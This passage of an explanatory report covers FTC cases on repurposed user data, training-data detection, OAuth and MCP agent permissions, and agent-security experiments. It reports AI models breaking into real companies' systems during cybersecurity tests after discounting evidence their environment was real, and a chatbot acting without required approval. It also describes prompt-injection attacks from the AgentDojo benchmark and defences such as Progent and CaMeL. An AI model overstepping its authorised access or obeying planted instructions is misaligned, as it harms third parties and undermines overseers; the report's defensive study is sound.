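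In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion fine, about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion (FTC figure). Very little of the fine can be attributed to its use of phone numbers, obtained for security, in advertising. Facebook was fined for breaking a 2012 order, including by sharing users' data with apps their friends had installed. The Department of Justice (2019) listed the use of the phone numbers as a separate violation of the FTC Act, and the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation (Bloomberg Law, *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe*, 2022). The specific remedy was a ban on using such numbers for advertising.

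Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses with phrases such as "Safeguard your account", and more than 140 million users supplied them for security, according to the FTC. From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter also used them to help companies target advertisements. Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising* reports that Twitter disclosed the practice itself in 2019. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million fine, which the FTC could demand because a 2011 order already forbade the company from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices.

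The complaint also accused Twitter of falsely claiming to comply with Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring data from Europe. According to the Department of Justice, the framework bans processing that is incompatible with the purposes users authorised. American authorities were therefore enforcing something close to purpose limitation, but only because Twitter had publicly promised to follow it.

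### Orders to delete models

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used photos from it to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses, as NBC News reported in 2019. It told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned on a feature called Friends, but the feature was allegedly on by default and some users could not turn it off. The company also allegedly kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

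In January 2021, the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Everalbum had to delete the photos and, within 90 days, any model developed wholly or partly with them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model retains the benefit of the data after the data is deleted. The FTC had used similar wording in an earlier order over data taken from Facebook users, but Everalbum was an ordinary app company that stood to lose a product.

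A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had deleted the models. Mintz (2024) cites this report as confirmation. The report is the company's own statement, though a false one would expose it to penalties. Paravision said it had already released a newer model built without Ever users' data, so losing the old ones mattered less than it might seem.

In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo weight-loss app collected the weight, meals and activity of children as young as eight, allegedly without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models built with the data. The alleged breach was in the collection itself, so the case is a better example of the remedy than of repurposing.

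Amazon's Alexa collects voice recordings to answer spoken requests. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition, and of failing to delete all the data parents had asked it to delete. Amazon paid $25 million, and the order required it to delete data and barred it from training on that data. The order did not require Amazon to delete existing models, though accounts of model deletion often include this case. A separate settlement announced the same day required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete existing models after its staff had viewed customers' private videos.

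The most recent case began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a start-up training facial recognition, about three million photos that people had uploaded for their profiles. The New York Times reported on Clarifai's use of the photos in 2019. On 30 March 2026 the FTC settled with OkCupid's operator and its parent, Match Group, without a fine (Ho, 2026, *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI*). The settlement forbids both companies to misrepresent how they handle data. Clarifai reportedly deleted the photos and the models afterwards.

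On the day of that settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) concludes that the FTC may stop using them. The FTC had already withdrawn a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation. That case did not concern repurposed data, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the withdrawal as a sign that the FTC will demand more evidence of harm to consumers. However, the FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it required an education company to delete unnecessary records after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data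 Breach* (2026).

CyberScoop points out that a deletion order could also apply to a large language model trained on improperly obtained data. Since nobody can reliably remove such data from a finished model, the developer would have to delete the whole model. That threat should deter developers more than a fine would, but a regulator will hesitate to order deletion if the data made up a tiny part of the training set and millions of people use the model.

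### Changed terms

A company can avoid a charge of deception by announcing the new use first. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Someone who asked about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not base advertising on conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics. People could adjust their advertising preferences, but they had to stop using the assistant to keep their conversations out altogether. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

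Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. That month it changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and Claude Code sessions unless the user declined, and would keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users saw a notice with the training setting already on and had until 8 October to choose. The terms for businesses did not change. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI also excludes business customers' data from training by default and requires people with personal accounts to opt out.

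Anthropic's change applied only to new or resumed conversations, which avoids the clearest legal risk. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of a children's reading course, which had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it already held. The company had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. However, an Anthropic user who resumed an old chat about an illness to ask one more question would bring the whole chat under the new terms.

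These announcements make the new use easier to detect than Twitter's was, but they don't show that people agreed to it in any strong sense. Most people leave a consent box as they find it, so a setting that is on by default will mainly collect the data of users who never made a decision.

### Unpublished research shared with AI tools

Two disputes in September 2026 concerned researchers who had put unpublished work into an AI company's product before that company announced a similar result.

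Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents had noticed a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme, similar to the pattern that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had already found the pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) traces Mestre's claim to his unpublished doctoral work.

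*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre, who had regularly discussed his work with Claude, wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from the conversations and said he would stop using the product. He did not allege deliberate copying. According to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

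Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The statement about training is surprisingly broad, since Anthropic's terms allow it to train on some consumers' chats. It may refer only to the Copenhagen transcripts or to the models used in the search. The agents could also plausibly have made the discovery independently, since they were searching DNA databases for unusual patterns of this kind.

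The other dispute was over the mathematics of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem in a personal collaboration. They put their drafts into several tools, including Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 15 August they obtained a proof that, under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, a smooth outside force can lead to infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of the corresponding result for the harder Navier–Stokes equations.

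Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had taken up the approach after hearing about the pair's progress. In a call two days before the announcement, he asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. He wrote that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer when he asked again about training. "I do not know whether our data was used", he wrote, adding that he was accusing no one of anything. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he has called for an independent investigation.

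OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that a rumour prompted the project on 1 September, and that the company later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication and states that "no specific user data was accessed". It also concedes that, "while unlikely", de-identified data from the pair's use of its products could have helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next day OpenAI told The New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

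The two statements are compatible if the concession was about older sessions. The later statement covers the weeks of the breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. It is also unclear which promise applied to the drafts, because Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster used Codex under a business or a personal agreement.

A similar method would not prove that OpenAI had used the drafts, since both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. The rumour alone may also have prompted OpenAI's work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggests that merely knowing a solution exists can now lead someone to spend millions of dollars on AI agents to find it first, which no restriction on stored chats would prevent.

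Both companies may be telling the whole truth, but the researchers can't check, because the companies own the records of which chats entered which training run and which employees opened those chats. Willison asks what it means when an AI company uses data to "improve model performance". Without an answer, users can't tell which uses the promise forbids.

### Planted records and membership tests

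Planted records, such as fake customers in a database, work best when a single observation is enough to reveal a forbidden use. Researchers used a phone number in much the same way to test Facebook's advertising.

A model may never repeat a planted phrase, so detecting training takes a statistical test. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed one in 2019. The owner generates a large number N of random strings, plants one in the data and keeps the rest secret. The owner then measures how probable the model finds each string and ranks them. The "exposure" of the planted string is

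exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank.

Among a million strings, a planted string that ranks first has an exposure of about 20, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. If the model never saw the planted string, every rank is equally likely, so the string has a one in a million chance of ranking first. The owner therefore knows the risk of a false accusation.

Missed detections are the larger problem. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London planted invented passages in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect passages repeated 100 times. With longer passages repeated 1,000 times, their test scored a randomly chosen text from the training set above one from outside it 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing. Johnny Wei and colleagues, also in 2024, detected random strings in BLOOM, a much larger model,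 if the strings had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. A developer that removes duplicates from its data would probably delete most of those copies.

A membership test checks whether a model was trained on an existing text by measuring whether the text is more predictable to the model than it should be. Nothing has to be planted in advance. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests barely beat guessing on most of the language models and text collections they tried. Some earlier tests had looked accurate only because the texts from outside the training set were newer, so the tests were detecting age. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger method that involves training many comparison models. Its AUC was still below 0.7 in realistic conditions, meaning that when given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the method ranked them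 wrongly about three times in ten. That is far too often to support an accusation.

Neither method would have helped Buckmaster much. An outsider cannot measure probabilities in an unreleased model, a draft may appear in the data only a few times, and a proof can use the draft's mathematical idea without repeating any of its sentences. A negative result would not have cleared OpenAI either.

### How well the penalties deter

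In four of the cases, the public record shows fairly clearly who exposed the use and how long it took to reach a settlement:

| Case | Who exposed it | First use to settlement | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook phone numbers | Academics and journalists | Under 4 years | $5 billion, mainly for other violations |
| Twitter phone numbers | Twitter | 9 years | $150 million |
| Everalbum photos | Journalists | Over 3 years | None |
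| OkCupid photos | Journalists | About 12 years | None |

The FTC did not discover any of these uses itself. Its powers to demand documents became useful only after someone else had given it a reason to investigate.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the misuse. Twitter's fine was about 3% of its 2021 revenue, or roughly $1.07 for each person who had supplied a number or address. Over the six years of the practice, Twitter took in more than $14 billion. If the security data raised that by 1%, the gain would have matched the fine, even if Twitter had been certain of being caught. The FTC also banned Twitter from profiting from the data, but that did not recover what it had already earned. The gain is not public, so nobody outside the company can work out whether it exceeded the fine.

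WW paid about 0.1% of a year's revenue and Amazon about 0.005%. Facebook's fine was much larger, and the FTC argues that a court would probably not have awarded more, because judges compare penalties with those in earlier cases. Even so, Facebook's share price rose when the amount leaked. The rule against fines for a first violation weakens deterrence further, since a company with no earlier violation can expect to lose only the data and perhaps a model. European regulators can fine a company for a first violation.

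FTC orders did not reliably prevent further violations. Facebook and Twitter were each under one when they misused the phone numbers, and in 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of breaching its newer order through different conduct. A narrow ban may work better than a general promise to be truthful. Anyone who can buy an advertisement can repeat the test for security phone numbers, but confirming that a company has deleted a model requires access to its servers.

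Known cases are also a poor guide to how common repurposing is. They include uses that showed up in an advertising tool, that a reporter noticed, or that the company disclosed, but leave out uses that had no visible effect. A company that quietly trained an internal model on its customers' support chats would probably never appear in the FTC's files.

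## Audits and incidents in deployed app and agent permissions

The companies in the FTC's cases kept the data on their own systems. An app or an AI agent usually gets data from another company's service, using an access token the user has approved. That service can refuse any request outside the token's limits, so the protection depends largely on how closely those limits fit the task.

### From one click to standing access

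Suppose the agent looking for the plumber's invoice asks for the gmail.readonly scope. It generates a random secret and opens a Google page in the user's browser. The page's address includes the agent's registered identifier, the scope, a return address and a hash of the secret, which is a value computed from the secret that can't be reversed to recover it. The user logs in and agrees. Google sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code, and the agent exchanges this code and the original secret for an access token. Google checks the secret against the hash, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

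Gmail checks the token on every request, but neither the token nor its scope records that the agent needed only one invoice. The access token expires after about an hour, which would suit this task. But a refresh token lets the agent keep getting new access tokens after it has found the invoice, because Google can't tell that the task is done. Refresh tokens are meant for programs that work while the user is away, such as an overnight backup.

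Many apps don't need this kind of access. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for Workspace, its office software. Seven needed data once, at installation, and 36 needed it only when the user did something in the app. The other 19 had to fetch data on a schedule. Yet most providers follow the same six-month rule as Google, and a few never end an app's access.

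### How the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools

An agent may need a mailbox, a calendar and an accounting system, each with its own interface. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives them a common interface. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "search mail", and an MCP client inside the agent's software lists those tools and calls them. The server can run on the user's computer or remotely. A remote mail server often needs its own Gmail permission, so one task may involve one grant from the user to the server and another from the server to the agent.

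The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version is dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that use it should follow OAuth, while local servers should take credentials from the computer's settings. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, tells the client which authorisation server can issue one, and should list the scopes the request needs. The client then goes through the OAuth steps above and specifies which MCP server the token is for.

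The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that an MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server and may not pass the client's token on to a service such as Gmail, for which it needs a separate token. These rules prevent some confused deputy attacks, because the mail server rejects a token issued for the calendar server. But they tie the token only to a server, so the agent can still use that server for any task the token's scopes allow.

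Scopes also tend to accumulate. If an agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should identify the missing scope in its reply. The client should then request that scope along with its earlier ones, so that it keeps the access it already had. An agent that searches mail in the morning and saves a file in the afternoon can end the day with a token for both. The core rules explain how to add scopes but include no step for giving them up when a task ends.

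The first request can also be too broad. If a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client knows too little about each server to choose, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. The experiments on consent notices suggest that few users will make that decision. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, but according to the same guidance, common mistakes include publishing every possible scope and bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts.

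Lasting access can be justified. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents may keep working long after the user has left, and may discover partway through that they need more access. An agent that waits three days for a supplier's reply could not finish its job if its access ended after an hour. The difficulty is that an agent with a five-minute job can get the same kind of long-lasting token.

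### Platform rules that add a purpose

Some platforms supplement permissions with rules about purpose. Since May 2024, Apple has required developers to declare why their apps use certain iPhone functions, such as those that report free disk space or the time since the phone last restarted. A company can combine these details to recognise a phone across apps, a practice called fingerprinting. Developers choose from Apple's list of approved reasons, such as checking whether there is room to save a file, and may use the information only for the reasons they declare. Apple rejects apps that omit a required reason.

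Apple can check automatically that a developer has declared a reason, but the phone supplies the same data whether or not the reason is true. In 2024 the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk reported that apps including Google Chrome, Instagram and Spotify sent such data off the phone, although their declared reasons required it to stay there. They tested only a few prominent apps, so their findings don't show how many apps comply.

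*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022), a larger study, examined Apple's privacy labels, in which developers declare what data their apps collect. Of the apps whose labels declared no data collection, about 80% contained a tracking library and about two thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened. The labels are separate from the declared reasons, but both rely on developers to describe their own apps.

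Google's Limited Use policy goes further, because it restricts what developers may do with data after they receive it. It covers the most sensitive scopes, including those for reading Gmail. Developers may use the data only to provide or improve features that are prominent in the app. They may not sell it or use it for advertising, and their employees may not read it except in narrow cases, such as a security investigation or when the user has agreed to share a message. A related policy forbids using Workspace data to train general-purpose AI models. The invoice agent may give an email to a language model to find the amount due, but its developer may not use the email to train a general-purpose model.

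Google tightened these rules in October 2018, a few months after The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of some email companies had read users' messages. Apps that handle the most sensitive data on their own servers must also pass a yearly security assessment. Google originally estimated that the assessment would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more, but it has since adopted a cheaper scheme. The rules led some developers to change what they offered. For example, the automation service IFTTT dropped most of its Gmail features in 2019.

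The assessment mainly tests whether an app protects data from intruders. A developer with well-secured servers could pass and still use the mail for a forbidden purpose. As a use control, Limited Use depends heavily on the developer's promise, although Google can cut off a developer it catches breaking it.

### Putting the task into the grant

Newer standards let a grant describe a particular action. Suppose the agent has found the invoice and, at 2 pm, the user wants it to pay Hill Plumbing £180 within the hour. A scope called "payments" would let it pay anyone any amount. RFC 9396, an internet standard from 2023 by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets the agent send the bank a structured description instead:

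```
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "180.00"},
  "creditorName": "Hill Plumbing",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(the plumber's account)"}
}]
```

The bank shows these details to the user and, if the user agrees, issues a token that carries them and expires at 3 pm. It must not also issue a refresh token, or the agent could get a new token when the hour ends. The bank refuses a payment of £1,800, a payment to another account, or any payment at 3:01. A forged invoice that arrives after the approval cannot change the amount or the payee.

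A user deceived by a forged invoice can still approve a valid token for the wrong account. The three limits also don't restrict the number of payments, so the agent could pay £180 five times before 3 pm unless the bank cancels the token after the first payment.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues proposed in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without asking the issuer. Suppose the bank gives the user's own software a broad payment token with the signature s₀ = HMAC(k, id). Here k is a key that only the bank knows, id identifies the token, and HMAC is a function that computes a signature from a key and a text. The software adds one condition at a time, using each signature as the key for the next:

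s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = Hill Plumbing")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount = £180")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 15:00")

The agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent requests a payment, the bank recomputes the chain from k, compares the result with s₃ and checks each condition. The agent can add a fourth condition before passing the token to a helper agent. It can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₂, which nobody can compute from s₃.

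A signed payment mandate is evidence of what the user approved. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact purchase and price. A user who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The merchant and the payment companies can check the signature before the payment and use it in a dispute. If a user agreed to £180 and the agent paid £1,800, the mandate would show the agreed price. A broader mandate, such as "boiler repairs up to £500", would give the agent more freedom and help settle fewer disputes.

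Payments suit these standards because a few fields describe them almost completely. A search is harder to specify because the agent doesn't know which message contains the invoice until it has looked. Gmail could offer access to one sender's mail for one month, which would exclude most of the mailbox, but Google would have to build and maintain that option. Li and colleagues note that providers who change their permissions must also keep existing apps working.

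### Audits of excess access

Researchers who audit permissions usually compare what an app requests with what its description suggests it needs. By that measure, Li and colleagues judged that 50 of the 62 apps they studied (81%) requested too much. Providers are partly to blame. The travel app TripIt, for example, needs booking details from confirmation emails, but Gmail has no scope for those alone. The 81% therefore reflects mismatches between permissions and apps' needs, whether or not developers could have requested less.

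Developers have some reason to ask for less data. In a separate test by Li and colleagues with 100 people, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse narrow requests than conventional ones. But a developer can make a narrow request only if the provider offers a narrow permission or other software, such as the researchers' filter on the user's device, removes the excess data.

Workplace apps can have much broader permissions, because an administrator can grant access to a whole organisation's data. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found 8,232 add-ins for Microsoft 365 office software. After combining several sources, they could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps. Some of the others may request no permissions, but the stores are also inconsistent about showing them. For example, the Wikipedia app showed permission information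 when installed in Teams but not in Word.

Longo and colleagues sorted the 1,069 apps into 24 groups by function and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their group. All three methods flagged 139 apps (13%). One of them, the desk-booking app Officely, requested permission to delete chat messages across the whole organisation. Another, Vacation Tracker, could change every employee's calendar.

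Unusual permissions aren't necessarily excessive. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their case notes support this for only about four. Of the other four, two were flagged for narrow permissions that few apps request, one requested too little to do its job, and one had broad permissions that seemed to fit its purpose. The method also misses excessive permissions that are common. Two notification apps that requested permission to read Teams conversations weren't flagged, because many other notification apps requested it too.

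Some servers for agents have no access control. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in the study's sample were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed over 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

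Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in all. Strict company access controls kept them from testing another 316, so the sample probably left out many of the best-protected servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though some of these were protected by fixed tokens or keys. In a wider group of 640 servers, the same audit counted 687 tools, available without a login, for running commands on the server's computer.

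*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that the most common sensitive functions were network and system functions, while 613 applications used file-handling functions. A program that organises documents has to handle files, so these counts show how much damage a compromised application could do, rather than how many applications have more access than they need.

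A product description is a poor standard for judging what an agent needs because one product performs many tasks. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, compares each action with the user's current request. It defines an action as excessive if it falls outside the authority the request conveys or isn't necessary for the task. Reading a file of passwords, for example, might be proper when the user asks the agent to repair a login system but excessive when the user asks for a summary of recent changes, a distinction that an audit of fixed permissions cannot make.

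### What commercial agents offer

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tried out in late May and early June 2026. The commercial products tended either to ask the user very often or to leave decisions to software that the user could barely inspect:

| Agent | Control offered | Gap the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", software sometimes approved an action without asking |
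| Claude Cowork | Approval of access to a folder | Users could not withdraw the access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval of every action covered by a permission | Users could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | None for its remote browser | The agent could open Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approval prompts, with optional automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool in a session |

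The Claude chatbot, for instance, created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The researchers found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. A user who picks that setting expects a prompt, and can't restrict exceptions without being told about them, although this draft was harmless and asking about everything causes approval fatigue. These products are closed and change quickly, so the table describes only what two researchers saw over a few weeks.

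The proposed systems often had clearer rules than the commercial agents but gave users less control over time. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. The commercial agents did better at letting users change their settings later, with exceptions such as Cowork's folder access. Eleven of the proposed systems expressed their policies formally, but none had a mathematical proof that its software enforced them.

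### Stolen tokens from a website chatbot

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections relied on OAuth tokens, and in August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told The Record there were at least 700 victims.

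The stolen tokens were valid, so the attacker could query Salesforce much as the chatbot could, without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce itself. Cloudflare, one affected customer, had used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but the chatbot's credential could also read the text of customer support cases (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

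A chatbot that passes on new enquiries has no obvious need to read old support cases in bulk, so a narrower permission would probably have prevented much of Cloudflare's loss. Cloudflare now recommends least privilege for connected apps and limits on the network addresses from which a credential can be used. An address limit could have stopped the thief even if the token still gave broad access. A short expiry would have helped less if the thief could also renew the token.

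The attacker did less damage where access was narrower. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to reach other accounts at the same companies.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

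The second case involved a configuration mistake rather than a stolen permission. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computer systems, and told the models they were in a simulation. But the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. The BBC reported in a July 2026 headline that three organisations were affected. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

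The models were given network access to attack simulated targets, but this purpose appeared only in their instructions, and they could also connect to real computers. Worse, the instructions gave them a false reason to think that every target was permitted. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

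A better-behaved model might have stopped when it saw that evidence. A firewall that allowed connections only to the test machines would have blocked the real targets whatever the model believed. It would also have made some tests harder to run, such as those that require a model to download ordinary software, unless the testers approved the sources in advance. A firewall must also be configured correctly, and configuration failed here. But testers can check the firewall before the test by trying to reach an outside address, which is much easier than predicting how a model will interpret ambiguous evidence.

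### What audits and incident reports miss

Most of the app audits measure permissions rather than behaviour. Longo and colleagues did not observe what any app did with its access, and Li and colleagues observed only 11 of their 62 apps in operation. An app's permissions don't show how much of its access it uses or whether it sells the data it reads, even when they fit its purpose exactly. The surveys of MCP servers are limited instead by which servers they can find. Zhou and colleagues found theirs through search engines for internet-connected devices, which can't reach servers inside a company's private network, where agents may handle its most sensitive records.

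Incident reports depend on someone noticing the incident and then telling the people affected. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned three days later, after the thief had finished, that it was a victim. It reconstructed the theft because some logs survived the thief's attempt to delete the evidence, but it warns that activity between two outside services is hard to record.

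Thieves are also easier to notice than companies that misuse their own access. The thief who took Cloudflare's data connected from unfamiliar addresses and exported a whole set of records at once. If Salesloft itself had read a few support cases a day to improve a product, the requests would have come from its usual address with its usual token, and Cloudflare would have had little reason to investigate.

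Cancelling a token doesn't necessarily stop the work it made possible. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a helper agent may continue after the main agent has changed its plan, a stored result may remain after access to its source has ended, and a queued message may go out after the user has withdrawn approval. Incident reports cover only actions that somebody took. Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers should record what an agent did and also test which unauthorised actions it could still take.

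## Controlled experiments with task-fitted agent permissions

Researchers can use simulated tasks to compare what happens under broader and narrower permissions, which is impossible for a past incident like the Drift thefts because nobody can rerun it with narrower tokens to see how much data the thief would still have taken.

### Tasks, attacks and measures

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. The agent receives one of 97 tasks and a set of simulated tools. In an attacked run, a tool returns text that an attacker planted, such as an email with instructions to send money to a stranger. Through this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker tries to turn the agent into a confused deputy.

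*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked runs for each model. It uses four measures common in this research. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share it completes when the planted text is present. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal. The fourth measure is the number of text tokens the models read and write per run. Some experiments also measure delay.

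An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so high utility under attack does not mean that the attack failed. A low attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence either, because an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero. Xu and colleagues tested a defence called DRIFT, which checks each call against a plan made in advance. With four of their 15 models, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks.

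### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. The agent then gets an explanation and can try something else.

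A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. It can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

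meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. A malicious email may fool the model into proposing a wider rule, but it can't bring that rule into force by itself.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly preserved the agent's usefulness. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, none of these attacks succeeded.

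These tests automatically approved every rule expansion to imitate a careless user. That makes the results more impressive in one way, but it also removes the approval step that Progent's guarantee depends on. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from how the model interpreted the request. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, though the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would see far fewer prompts than with an agent that asks about every command.

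Shi and colleagues also let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. The low attack rate therefore shows that Progent restricted what the agent did, but not that it kept the agent from reading data the task didn't need.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and documents. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these records against policies written as code. A policy might let a document go only to people who can already open it.

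The design combines information flow control with capabilities. Text hidden in an email can change a value, such as an amount, but it can't add a step to the program.

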